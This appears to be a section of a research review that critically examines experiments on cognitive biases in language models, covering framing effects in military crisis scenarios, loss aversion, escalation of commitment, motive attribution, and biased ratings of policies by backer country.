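All three options are worth 0.5 points on average, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer any of them. Each model answered each version of the seven scenarios 25 times, for 1,750 decisions. A further version, written in mathematical symbols, added 800, for a total of 2,550.

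In the maritime crisis, the model leads State A, and State B's navy has occupied an island chain that State A claims. The model can negotiate to recover half the waters, match State B with a proportional naval force, or escalate with an operation of overwhelming force. Payne scored these options 0, 1 and 2 for risk, respectively. In the loss version, the crisis is framed as one in which State A may permanently lose waters that belong to it, while in the gain version it is framed as an opportunity to extend State A's control.

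| Maritime crisis | Negotiate (0) | Match (1) | Escalate (2) | Mean risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss version | 30 | 93 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Gain version | 65 | 54 | 0 | 0.45 |

The loss mean is (93 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 124, and the gain mean is 54 / 119. The difference, about 0.31, is the framing effect. A positive number means riskier choices in the loss version, as prospect theory predicts. The rows add up to less than 125 because Payne discarded answers that his program could not read. Of the 35 military answers he discarded, 32 came from gain versions, which could have distorted the comparison. But even if all six missing answers in this gain version had been "match", the effect would still be close to 0.3.

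His counts give these results for the six scenarios in English, with differences taken from the unrounded means:

| Scenario | Loss version | Gain version | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 1.78 | 0.12 | +1.66 |
| Border dispute | 0.75 | 0.32 | +0.42 |
| Maritime crisis | 0.77 | 0.45 | +0.31 |
| Business merger | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.03 |
| Trade route dispute | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
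| Career change | 0.12 | 0.63 | −0.51 |

The seventh scenario, a French translation of the border dispute, had an effect of 0.18.

The largest framing effect in Payne's table is in a civilian scenario, the championship game, and is about four times the size of the largest military one. The career scenario also has a bigger effect than any military scenario, though in the opposite direction. These results contradict his abstract, which says that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. But the two territorial disputes did produce more consistent results. All five models took more risk in the loss versions of both, whereas only one of the three civilian scenarios had an effect in the predicted direction.

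The size of the effect varied by model. An asterisk marks p < 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20.

| Model | Maritime crisis | Border dispute | Trade route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.44* | +0.64* | +0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | +0.40* | +0.56* | +0.08 |
| o3 | +0.28* | +0.27* | +0.08 |
| GPT-4o | +0.23 | +0.43* | −0.08 |
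| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.36* |

With 25 answers per version, an effect of 0.24 is too small to distinguish from chance, so the blanks for Gemini don't show that it lacked the bias. Payne calls the two Claude variants the most hawkish of the group, but a framing effect measures only how much a model's answers change between versions. A model that chose "match" every time would have an effect of zero and still be more aggressive than one that matched only when threatened.

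Across the 720 readable English-language decisions about State A and State B, the models chose "escalate" only once. Payne takes this as a sign that earlier warnings about escalation by models were too simple. But in 75% of the loss versions of the maritime crisis, the models sent warships to confront an occupying navy, which also raises the level of force, whatever the option is called.

### Whether the wording changed or the situation did

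A framing effect requires the same options under two descriptions, but the two versions of the championship game describe different situations. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. Half a point is enough to win a tied game, so a coach who only wants the title should take the certain option. A coach who is 15 points behind gains nothing by limiting the damage and might as well try anything. An unbiased coach who only wants the title would therefore score 0 in the gain version and close to 2 in the loss version. The models scored 0.12 and 1.78. GPT-4o's explanation that an all-out attack was "the only realistic chance" of affecting the result is good reasoning when a game is nearly lost.

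The career scenario also changes the facts between versions, which may explain why its result reversed. In the loss version, the model's industry is laying people off, and the safe option is a guaranteed job in a stable field, which many sensible people would take. The models chose the safe option 87% of the time in this version and 42% of the time in the gain version, which has no layoffs.

The military scenarios have a subtler form of this fault. In the loss version of the maritime crisis, State A is defending its own waters. In the gain version, the waters are disputed and State B's provocation gives State A an excuse to take more. Force is easier to justify in self-defence, and giving way to an occupier may invite further occupations. Both considerations appeared in o3's stated reasons for choosing to match in one of the loss versions. An impartial observer might also be more willing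 to use force in the loss versions, so the effects of 0.31 and 0.42 may come from a distorted attitude to risk, from ordinary judgments about rights and deterrence, or from both.

The result still matters for anyone who might consult a model in a crisis. Both sides in a territorial dispute usually think the land is theirs, so each would describe the situation to its model in terms of loss and get the more forceful advice.

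Another difficulty is that the military loss versions contain no certain loss, whereas people in the $900 problem gamble to escape one. Every military option either secures some territory or has no effect. If a model still treats these versions as losses, its choices look little like human ones. Suppose that State A stands to lose two points and each option saves some of them. Negotiating would mean losing 1.5 points for certain, matching would mean losing either 1 or 2 with equal chances, and escalating would mean a 25% chance of losing nothing and a 75% chance of losing 2. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, and with λ left out as before, these options feel like losses of 1.43, 1.38 and 1.15, so the typical person should escalate. In the gain version, the same formula values negotiating at 0.54, matching at 0.42 and escalating at 0.54, so matching should be the least popular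 choice. The models almost never escalated, and they chose to match in about 38% of their answers to the military gain versions.

The most likely reason is that the models' choices reflected consequences that the points leave out, such as casualties, sanctions and a wider war. Payne suggests something similar when he writes that diplomatic language brings out a "responsible actor" in the models. The payoffs are also odd because escalation promises 2 points, while the whole disputed area is worth only 1 if half the waters are worth 0.5.

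A cleaner test would keep the facts fixed and change only the wording. For example, if 600 soldiers are surrounded and one plan will certainly bring out 200 of them, the experimenter can describe the outcome as 200 saved or as 400 killed. But some people take "200 saved" to mean "at least 200", so the two descriptions can still differ in meaning. Payne cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which the framing effect in a well-known problem of this type largely disappeared once Mandel accounted for how people read the numbers.

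The version in symbols was supposed to show that the bias comes from language. GPT-4o and o3 received a starting point (below zero in the loss version, zero in the gain version), the three sets of odds, and an instruction to find the action with the highest expected value. They declared the actions equally good in 396 of 400 answers. But the prompt also contained the value function

V(Δ) = Δ

where Δ is the change from the starting point. This tells the model to value every point equally. Indifference is then the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, and someone with a strong taste for gambling would give it too. To test the role of the story, an experimenter would have to remove it and still ask the model what it prefers.

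Payne came closer to this when he repeated the exercise and made the models pick one action. The models chose the certain half point in all 399 readable answers, in both the gain and loss versions. He interprets this as an aversion to variance that the models brought to the task, and o3 did write that taking the risk-free option was a natural way to break a tie. But the certain option was also listed first, so a habit of picking the first of several equal options would have produced the same result.

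No people answered any of these scenarios, so it's impossible to say whether the models copied the human pattern, exaggerated it or weakened it.

### Choices between plain gambles

Payne's experiment cannot show whether models are loss averse, because none of its options sets a possible gain against a possible loss. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, included such bets and tested newer models. In June 2026 they offered nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choices between a coin toss and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. A third of the choices involved only gains, a third involved only losses, and a third set a possible gain against a possible loss.

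Estimates of the models' loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The highest was for Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices no formula fitted well. Marks and Vollberg describe the models' loss aversion as weak, inconsistent and far below human levels, but they use human benchmarks of 2.25 and 1.96. A model with a λ of 1 would look ordinary compared with the lowest of the recent human estimates, 1.07.

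Most of the models mainly chose the option with the higher expected value. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 nano, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 took the gamble in at least 94% of cases where its expected value was higher, and in at most 10% where it was lower. This consistency makes λ hard to measure. If a model accepts a coin toss to win £5 or lose £4 and refuses one to win £4 or lose £5, any λ between 0.8 and 1.25 fits its choices. In a second experiment, about buying stocks, Marks and Vollberg rejected five of their six estimates for this reason.

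When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, eight of the nine models usually took the sure amount, gambling 11% to 38% of the time, while GPT-4o mini gambled 57% of the time. o3 and GPT-4o also favored the sure amount in such ties in the symbolic task. In this experiment, the gamble was listed first in half of the choices, so the order of the options can't explain the preference. These percentages combine gains, losses and mixed bets, and the preference for certainty could be weaker among losses alone. Still, they suggest a cautious default, whereas the textbook pattern for losses is risk-seeking.

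Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing each amount would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. When each question came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale and losses of the same size only about halfway down. People given this task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally, so the difference is a good candidate for a machine-specific tendency. It mostly disappeared when a model rated all the amounts together, and it did not appear in the models' choices. Asking a model how losses feel could therefore mislead an experimenter about how it would act.

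Few studies give models and people the same gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 models and 360 Americans, though all its questions were built from only three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Those trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost exactly as if they were maximizing the average payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, departed from this pattern much more, but not in a particularly human way. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku matched people best, with a correlation of only 0.42.

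Ge and colleagues report that switching between gains and losses affected conversational models more than it affected people, and reasoning models hardly at all. This sounds like an exaggerated human bias. Their formula for consistency points elsewhere:

1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the share of choices that go to a particular option. A person who takes a sure gain 80% of the time and a sure loss 20% of the time gets the top score of 1, although this reversal is exactly what prospect theory describes. A model that always takes the sure amount gets 0. The low scores of conversational models therefore mean that their preferences did not reverse when the signs did. A fixed preference for certainty would have this effect, and so would a fixed preference for one position on the list, and these models were very sensitive to the order of the options.

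The people in this experiment are also an awkward benchmark, because as a group they chose almost at random between losses, according to the fitted parameters.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with lists of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. The leading reasoning models' choices changed only moderately, but conversational models moved much further from the average-payoff answer and chose more like people. Experiments with stated odds may therefore underestimate how biased some models are when they have to work out the chances from events, as they would in a real crisis.

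Other researchers doubt that prospect theory describes models well enough for its parameters to mean anything. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had seven models choose between lotteries in 35 pairs, 256 times each. Their estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.01 to 4.0, compared with 2.63 for people in an earlier study with the same lotteries. Before interpreting these estimates, they checked how well prospect theory's formula predicted each model's choices, and two of the seven models failed the check. One was Qwen2.5-14B, whose λ of 1.91 was the closest to the human figure. The formula predicted its choices only slightly better than guessing, so that estimate was close to meaningless.

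The λ of 4.0 came from GPT-5 mini, which would make it far more loss averse than people. But Wang and colleagues had told the model not to calculate expected values, so that it would imitate the quick, intuitive answers economists want from human participants. Marks and Vollberg gave no such instruction to GPT-5 nano, a smaller model in the same family, and its λ was between 1.00 and 1.04. The instruction may not fully explain the difference, because the models and lotteries also differed. Wang and colleagues also found that λ changed when they replaced percentages with phrases such as "highly likely". Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether reading a scientific abstract about loss aversion could induce it.

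Smaller models show a similar divide. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the Qwen3 models that think before answering had a λ of about 1. Several models that answered without thinking gave unstable results, and in some cases they seemed more willing to bet when the possible loss was larger. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the question than an attitude to losses.

These results make the imitation hypothesis look weak for reasoning models offered plain gambles with stated odds. They are harder to reconcile with the territorial disputes, where o3 and the thinking version of Claude took significantly more risk in the loss versions. o3 did so even though it calculated the expected values in about 85% of its military answers. One explanation is that a story triggers a bias that calculation cannot remove. Another is that the expected values were tied, so the model chose based on other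 information, including who owned the waters. Testing reasoning models and people together on a military story with the same facts in both versions would separate these explanations, but nobody appears to have done this.

### Spending more on a failing course

Escalation of commitment can also keep a losing government fighting, and the evidence on whether models show it is mixed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) gave 20 models 30,000 tests for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some models. Each test compares a model's answers to two nearly identical management decisions, one of which contains something meant to trigger the bias. According to *CogBias* (2026), the models in that study recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value.

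Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found the opposite in OpenAI's o4-mini, at least when it worked alone. They adapted a classic experiment in which a finance executive gives $10 million to one of two company divisions. Five years later, the executive learns how that division has done and divides another $20 million between the two. In the original study, people gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. The table shows how much o4-mini gave to the division that had received the first investment.

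| | Division failed | Division recovered |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini made the first investment | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor made it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The financial record is the same whoever made the first investment, so responsibility for it should not affect later spending. This means the result can be interpreted without knowing the ideal allocation. Being responsible for the first investment makes people spend more on a failing division, but it made o4-mini spend about half a million dollars less. This is a small reversal of the human bias, observed in a single model.

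The results changed when Barkett and colleagues had two copies of o4-mini discuss the decision. Two equal partners stuck with the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy made the decision and the other only advised. Research on people also suggests that groups make this error worse. The published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that the average share of the money going to the consumer products division was 99.2% for the equal partners and 48.7% across all 500 trials. But the equal partners account for 251 of the trials, so they alone would bring the overall average to at least 49.8%. One of the numbers must be wrong, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

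In the last study by Barkett and colleagues, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over two decades. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. They attribute this to the character's identity and the pressures on him, which included a divorce and a child's college fees. But his stock options were also tied to the division, so he had a financial reason to support it. The study had no comparison group without the stock options or the long history, so we can't separate the effect of attachment to a past decision from that of self-interest.

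## Experiments on how models judge an adversary's motives and proposals

The fundamental attribution error and reactive devaluation both involve judging another party, so they cannot arise in a choice between gambles. The experiments on models test only judgments similar to these two biases, and their results point in opposite directions. Models judged an unknown person's motives more charitably than people did, but most models gave a policy a lower score when China or Russia supported it.

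### A whistleblower's motives

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) gave models a story about Dr Bauer, a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services the colleague never provided. Bauer either tells nobody or reports the fraud to the clinic, the authorities or a national newspaper. The models rated twelve statements about his motives from 1 to 6. Three statements concerned duty, three a wish to help others, three self-interest, and three a wish to harm others, for example by humiliating them. The human ratings came from an earlier study by Brotzeller and colleagues, which had samples of 125 and 742 people.

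Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, rated Bauer's wish to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did, depending on what he did with the information. When Bauer reported the fraud, four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated his wish to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and his wish to help higher. Gemma's lower ratings did not simply reflect a kinder view of him, because when he kept quiet it rated him below the human average on every motive, including duty and the wish to help.

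In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found the same pattern when they compared five older models with the same human samples. The models roughly agreed with people about which of Bauer's decisions reflected well on his character, but not about why he had made them. The table shows how much the ratings of two motives rose or fell when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from the smaller sample.

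| | Wish to help | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People saw more malice in reporting than in silence, but no greater wish to help. All five models saw a greater wish to help in reporting, and three of them also saw slightly less malice. People who thought Bauer more malicious also thought less of his character overall, but this link was weaker in four of the five models.

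Bauer is fictional, so nobody can say whether the people or the models judged him correctly. But the ratings show that these models are less suspicious than people in the same task, which would not happen if they simply copied human judgments.

The difference was starker when Wu and Shi let Gemma answer in its own words. In the human version of this task, 201 people read about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that his colleagues gave customers misleading advice, and wrote down why they thought he acted as he did. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of the four versions of the story. Depending on the version, 8.5% to 16.3% of the human answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with 0% to 1% of Gemma's.

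Wu and Shi then added one sentence that gave Stephan a grudge against his colleagues, and the share rose to between 55% and 93%. A control sentence of the same length, about Stephan moving an armchair in his apartment, left it at 0% to 7%. Gemma can evidently attribute malice, but it rarely does so unless the story gives it a reason. No people read the version with the grudge, so we don't know how Gemma's reaction compares with a human one. That comparison matters more for a crisis, because adversaries usually have a history.

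### Is the suspicion absent or hidden?

A model could rate malice low because it forms no impression of malice. It could also form one and leave it out of the answer, perhaps because post-training penalised unkind remarks about people who report fraud. The second kind of model would be a worse adviser in a crisis, since its unstated suspicion might still affect its recommendations while its description of the adversary stayed mild.

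Wu and Shi tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining Gemma's activations, the numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes text. They used 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. For each motive, they built a probe by finding the weighted sum of activations that best identified the texts stating that motive.

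They then ran the story about Dr Bauer up to the point where Gemma was about to give its rating, and took two readings there. The internal reading came from the probe. The expressed rating came from the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the digits 1 to 6. Wu and Shi put both on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. If Gemma withholds a motive, the internal reading should be higher than the rating. These are the results when Bauer reported the fraud to the clinic:

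| Motive | Internal reading | Expressed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Wish to help | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma greatly overstated the virtues. Its internal reading for the wish to help was close to zero, yet its rating was near the level for texts that state such a wish outright. The two malevolent motives were weak in both the internal reading and the rating, so Wu and Shi conclude that Gemma isn't hiding malice and has little to hide. Their probe could detect malice when it was present. When the story said that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A grudge raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

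The conclusion about malice is less secure than the one about virtue. Gemma's malice rating was lower than the internal reading by 0.12 when Bauer went to the clinic and by 0.15 when he went to the authorities, as it would be if Gemma were withholding malice. Neither gap was statistically significant, but 0.15 is not negligible next to the effect of a grudge. The 95% intervals for the rating minus the internal reading, −0.12 to 0.06 and −0.15 to 0.06, are also strange because each estimate lies at the very end of its interval. Wu and Shi got these intervals by refitting the probe on random resamples of the 70 events, so nearly all the refitted probes must have found less withholding than the original did. It is safer to say that Gemma withholds little malice, if any. Wu and Shi acknowledge that this kind of probe could also miss malice that the model represents in some other form.

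They also changed the activations instead of only reading them. As they added more of the difference between the average activations for malicious texts and for the opposite texts, Gemma's ratings of malice rose smoothly, reaching the human average when most of the difference had been added. At that point its ratings of self-interest had also risen nearly to the human level, but its ratings of the wish to help, which were already too high, had risen further. The ratings therefore depend on what the probe measures, although no single adjustment made Gemma judge Bauer as people do.

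These results would still be consistent with the imitation hypothesis if the base model had absorbed human suspicion and post-training had then removed it. Wu and Shi also ran the base version of Gemma, and its internal readings of malice were no higher. This is weak evidence, because the base model hardly used the rating scale. Its ratings for texts that stated opposite motives differed by only about half a point, compared with more than two points for the post-trained model.

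### Blaming the person or the circumstances

The whistleblower experiments concern motives, but they do not test for the fundamental attribution error, because such a test has to offer the situation as an alternative to character. A sense of duty and spite are both part of someone's character, so a model that explains everything by duty would make the error just as fully as one that explains everything by spite, although its explanation would be more charitable.

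Earlier benchmarks tested for the error in settings far from conflict. Malberg and colleagues included it among their 30 biases, using decisions by managers. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for it, on a scale where 0 means that the trigger for the bias made no difference and 1 is the largest possible shift. The model scored 0.05 for "not invented here", the tendency to mark down ideas from outside one's own organisation, which is the closest bias in the benchmark to reactive devaluation. In-group bias was one of the strongest biases, averaging 0.41 across the 20 models, but GPT-4o scored 0.00. There are no human scores to compare these with, so they can't show whether a model has more or less of a bias than people.

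Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, asked three models why a named person had succeeded or failed at something, such as an exam. The models could attribute the result to effort, ability, the difficulty of the task or luck. Raj and colleagues scored the answers with

d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

where each p is the probability that the model gave to that answer. A positive score means that the model explains the result by the person, and a negative score by the circumstances.

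In general, the models credited people for success and blamed circumstances for failure. According to Malle's review of the human studies, people explain their own behaviour this way but are harder on others, so the models seem to have judged strangers as people judge themselves. However, Raj and colleagues report that the models often blamed Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures. The smallest model also departed from the pattern by attributing success as well as failure to luck and difficulty. Failing an exam harms nobody else, whereas a government in a crisis has to work out why an adversary has harmed it.

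A benchmark by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, comes closer to that problem. In one of its stories, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but picks that building anyway, and the soldier who fires also knows. The model has to say how responsible each person is and how much blame they deserve. Someone prone to the attribution error would give too little weight to the soldier's orders.

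Across 7,639 questions, the 32 models agreed only partly with the human answers, and larger models tended to agree more. Yu and colleagues also trained probes to find directions in the models' activations for features such as whether the person had acted freely. When they shifted the activations along some of these directions, the models' judgments changed as psychological theory predicts. At least some models therefore represent the pressure of a situation and use it in judging blame. But the human answers came from two psychology experts, and the study kept only the questions on which the two agreed. A model that disagreed with them did not necessarily make the layperson's error, and its level of agreement doesn't show how it compares with ordinary people.

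### The same policy with a different backer

Models were charitable towards Dr Bauer but not towards governments. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked four models to score two policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support). One policy would create a shared digital customs platform, and the other a shared platform for reporting cyber incidents. Neither would change existing national powers. Versions of each description differed only in the last sentence, which named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter of the policy.

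In the table, the number before the slash is the average score when the model gave only a number. The number after it is the average when the model also had to give a short justification.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
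| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

When giving only a number, Gemini scored the same policies almost 49 points lower when Russia supported them than when the United States did. GPT-5 and Claude had smaller gaps of about 14 to 18 points for China and Russia, and DeepSeek had no significant gaps.

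Chupilkin ran each combination of policy and backer ten times, so each average is based on 20 answers. That is enough to establish a gap of 15 points or more for these two policies. More runs would make the measurements for these policies more precise, but wouldn't show how far the result generalises. Chupilkin presents the numbers as properties of this set-up, not as stable traits of the models.

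Asking for a justification affected the models very differently. DeepSeek's gap between the United States and Russia grew from 4 points to 27, while Gemini's gap for China shrank from 35 points to 16. The prompt asked for the score first and the justification second, so if DeepSeek answered in that order, the reasons it wrote can't explain its lower score for Russia. The request itself must have lowered the score, perhaps because it made the task resemble a policy assessment, a kind of writing in which geopolitical worries are common.

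In their justifications, the models cited American or European support as a sign of credibility, but raised concerns about surveillance, dependence and, in DeepSeek's words, "ulterior motives" when the support was Chinese or Russian. This suggests both a bonus for Western backing and a penalty for Chinese or Russian backing. The experiment had no version without a backer, so we can't tell how much each effect contributes to each gap.

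The wording of the task raises another doubt. Chupilkin told the models that this was "a survey simulation task" and that they were not expressing a personal political opinion. A model could reasonably treat this as a request to predict how survey respondents would answer. Since much of the training text comes from Western countries, its predictions may well reflect a typical Western respondent.

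### Learned associations, not loyalty

DeepSeek's model never significantly favoured policies backed by China, and it marked them down when it had to justify its scores. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so this result doesn't fit the idea that models favour their developers' side.

In an earlier experiment, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found something similar when they varied the stated author of a text. They had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author. Others attributed the statement to "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, or a language model.

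Average agreement was above 90% when the models did not know the source. Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most of all in DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its agreement fell by about 6 points across all topics and by 24 points on politics and international relations. On those topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points and o3-mini's by less than 3, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

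Germani and Spitale suggest that the models expect people to share their government's position and mark a statement down when it doesn't fit its author. The models' explanations read more like this than like distrust. DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when "a person" had written it, but 0% when the author was a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold Beijing's claim to the island. Similarly, Grok 2's score for a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when its author was said to be American.

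In reactive devaluation, people devalue an adversary's peace plan because the adversary wants it, whereas DeepSeek marked down Chinese authors for saying what China's government does not want. The mismatch explanation implies that DeepSeek should mark down a statement in line with Beijing's position little or not at all when the author is Chinese. The results for statements on the war in Gaza are roughly consistent with this. DeepSeek agreed with them slightly more when the author was Chinese and slightly less when the author was American.

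The mismatch explanation does not easily fit Chupilkin's policies, because China's support for a customs platform would not be surprising. The models seem instead to have associated China and Russia with particular risks. Neither kind of association amounts to taking a side. The mismatch explanation does fit the case that looks most like loyalty. When Germani and Spitale told DeepSeek that it had itself written a statement supporting Taiwan's independence, its score for the statement fell from 50% to 0%, because the statement contradicted the One-China policy. DeepSeek's answers reflected the same assumption about a Chinese model as about a Chinese person, that each would hold China's official view.

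### Why this is not yet reactive devaluation

In the peace-plan study by Maoz and colleagues, the bias depended on which side the reader was on. Chupilkin did not assign the models a side, but they still judged China and Russia less favorably, and they might do the same while working for the Chinese government.

In practice, an American official who asked Gemini about a Chinese proposal would get an answer biased against it, which is a hawkish error if the distrust is unwarranted. A Chinese official using the same model would get answers that rated his own government's proposals lower and favoured American ones, which in a negotiation is a dovish error. Reactive devaluation, by contrast, would push both officials towards rejecting the other's offer.

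A state may also back a policy that others wrote, and its support can affect who joins, who pays and who runs the system. The policy's prospects can therefore depend on who backs it, even if the text stays the same.

The lower scores may be justified, since a government could sensibly worry about sharing reports of its own cyber weaknesses on a platform that Russia supports. Claude's scores are consistent with that worry. It scored the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, and 8 points lower with Chinese support. For the cyber platform, the gaps were about 29 and 27 points. Gemini's scores are harder to justify, because it scored the customs platform 48.5 points lower for Russian support, although that policy mostly concerned export paperwork.

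A test based on the United Nations Security Council has the same weakness. In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) took resolutions that the Council had adopted, told four models that one of the five permanent members had vetoed them, and asked which member had most likely done it. Mistral's model named Russia about 89% of the time, Llama 3.3 about 68% and Qwen3 about 54%. GPT-4o mini instead named the United States about 60% of the time.

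Choi and colleagues count every such answer as bias, because nobody had voted against these resolutions. But the question states that there was a veto, and Russia and the United States have used the veto far more in recent decades than Britain or France, so an impartial observer would also name them often. Another of their tests compares the models' opinions with voting records. For six of the Council's eight functions, all four models called China irresponsible or uncooperative more often than its record implied. This looks more like a real distortion, though the comparison depends on how Choi and colleagues weighted the votes.

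### Charity towards people, suspicion of states

The two sets of results can be reconciled if models judge motives charitably by default and become suspicious when the prompt, or what they have learned about a name, gives them a reason. Gemma attributed almost no malice to Stephan until one sentence in the prompt gave him a grudge. Models may suspect a named state without such a sentence, because their training text contains many reports about Russian hacking and Chinese surveillance.

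The tasks also differ in other ways. Dr Bauer exposes a fraud, which most people consider good, and the question is why he did it. Chupilkin's models judged whether a policy was worth supporting, and a risk can be a good reason to oppose one whatever its backer intends. Post-training may also discourage accusations against individuals more than criticism of governments. None of these studies can separate these explanations.

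An experimenter could separate two explanations for models' suspicion by attributing the same ambiguous act to a private person, an invented state and a real one. Suppose a neighbour moves troops towards the border after an election. If learned associations cause the suspicion, models should be charitable to "State B" and suspicious of Russia. If models are harsher on governments than on people, they should suspect both states. The result affects how much we can learn about crises between real countries from simulations with invented ones, since invented names might make a model look more trusting than it would be in use.

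### A direct test of reactive devaluation

To test for the bias itself, an experimenter would assign a model to one side of a dispute and ask it to rate an offer, keeping the text the same but attributing it to the model's own government, a neutral country or the adversary. The neutral source is needed because comparing only the two sides wouldn't show whether the model rates the adversary's offer lower or its own government's offer higher. None of the studies above ran this test, and there may be no published experiment that has.

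With real countries, the model should also take each side in turn. Suppose that a model scores an offer as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Model acts for | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 50 |
| China | 75 | 65 |

Acting for the United States, the model prefers its own side's offer by 30 points. Acting for China, it prefers its own side's offer by −10 points, meaning that it likes the American one better. If the preference for one's own side and the preference for American offers simply add up, then

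side + name = 30

side − name = −10

so the side is worth 10 points and the name 20. Only the 10 points would be evidence of a bias like the human one. An experiment without assigned sides would measure the 20 points and could easily mistake them for reactive devaluation. Using the neutral source as well would show whether the 10 points come from marking down the adversary or from favouring one's own government.

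Parts of this design already exist. In another of their tests, Choi and colleagues had models vote as permanent members of the Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that the Council had failed to adopt. They compared the votes with the real ones but did not vary who had proposed the resolution. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), a model plays one party to a legal dispute, reads a final proposal and says whether it accepts, rejects or is undecided. Varying the proposal's source in that prompt would make it a small test of reactive devaluation. It would be useful to ask for a decision as well as a score, because a government can dislike an offer and still accept it.

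The voting results also show that a model assigned a side, such as one told to be a Chinese diplomat, may perform a stereotype. GPT-4o mini, acting for China or Russia, opposed resolutions much more than those countries had, while all four models made the United States, Britain and France more supportive than they were. The experimenter should therefore test the model both when told to act as an official and when told to advise the government on what would serve it best. If the model devalued the adversary's offers only when playing the official, it would be imitating human bias on request, but it would be more worrying if it devalued them when giving advice.

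As with the peace plans, the terms should leave little to interpret. The model should also estimate how likely the other side is to comply. If its scores fall only as much as its compliance estimates, the model has not devalued the offer itself, and the remaining question is whether those estimates are reasonable. Models may also doubt that the described events could happen when a particular country is involved. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a benchmark that swaps the name of the aggressor in otherwise identical conflicts, includes a version with an instruction to treat the scenario as hypothetical and its facts as accurate. The same instruction would help here.

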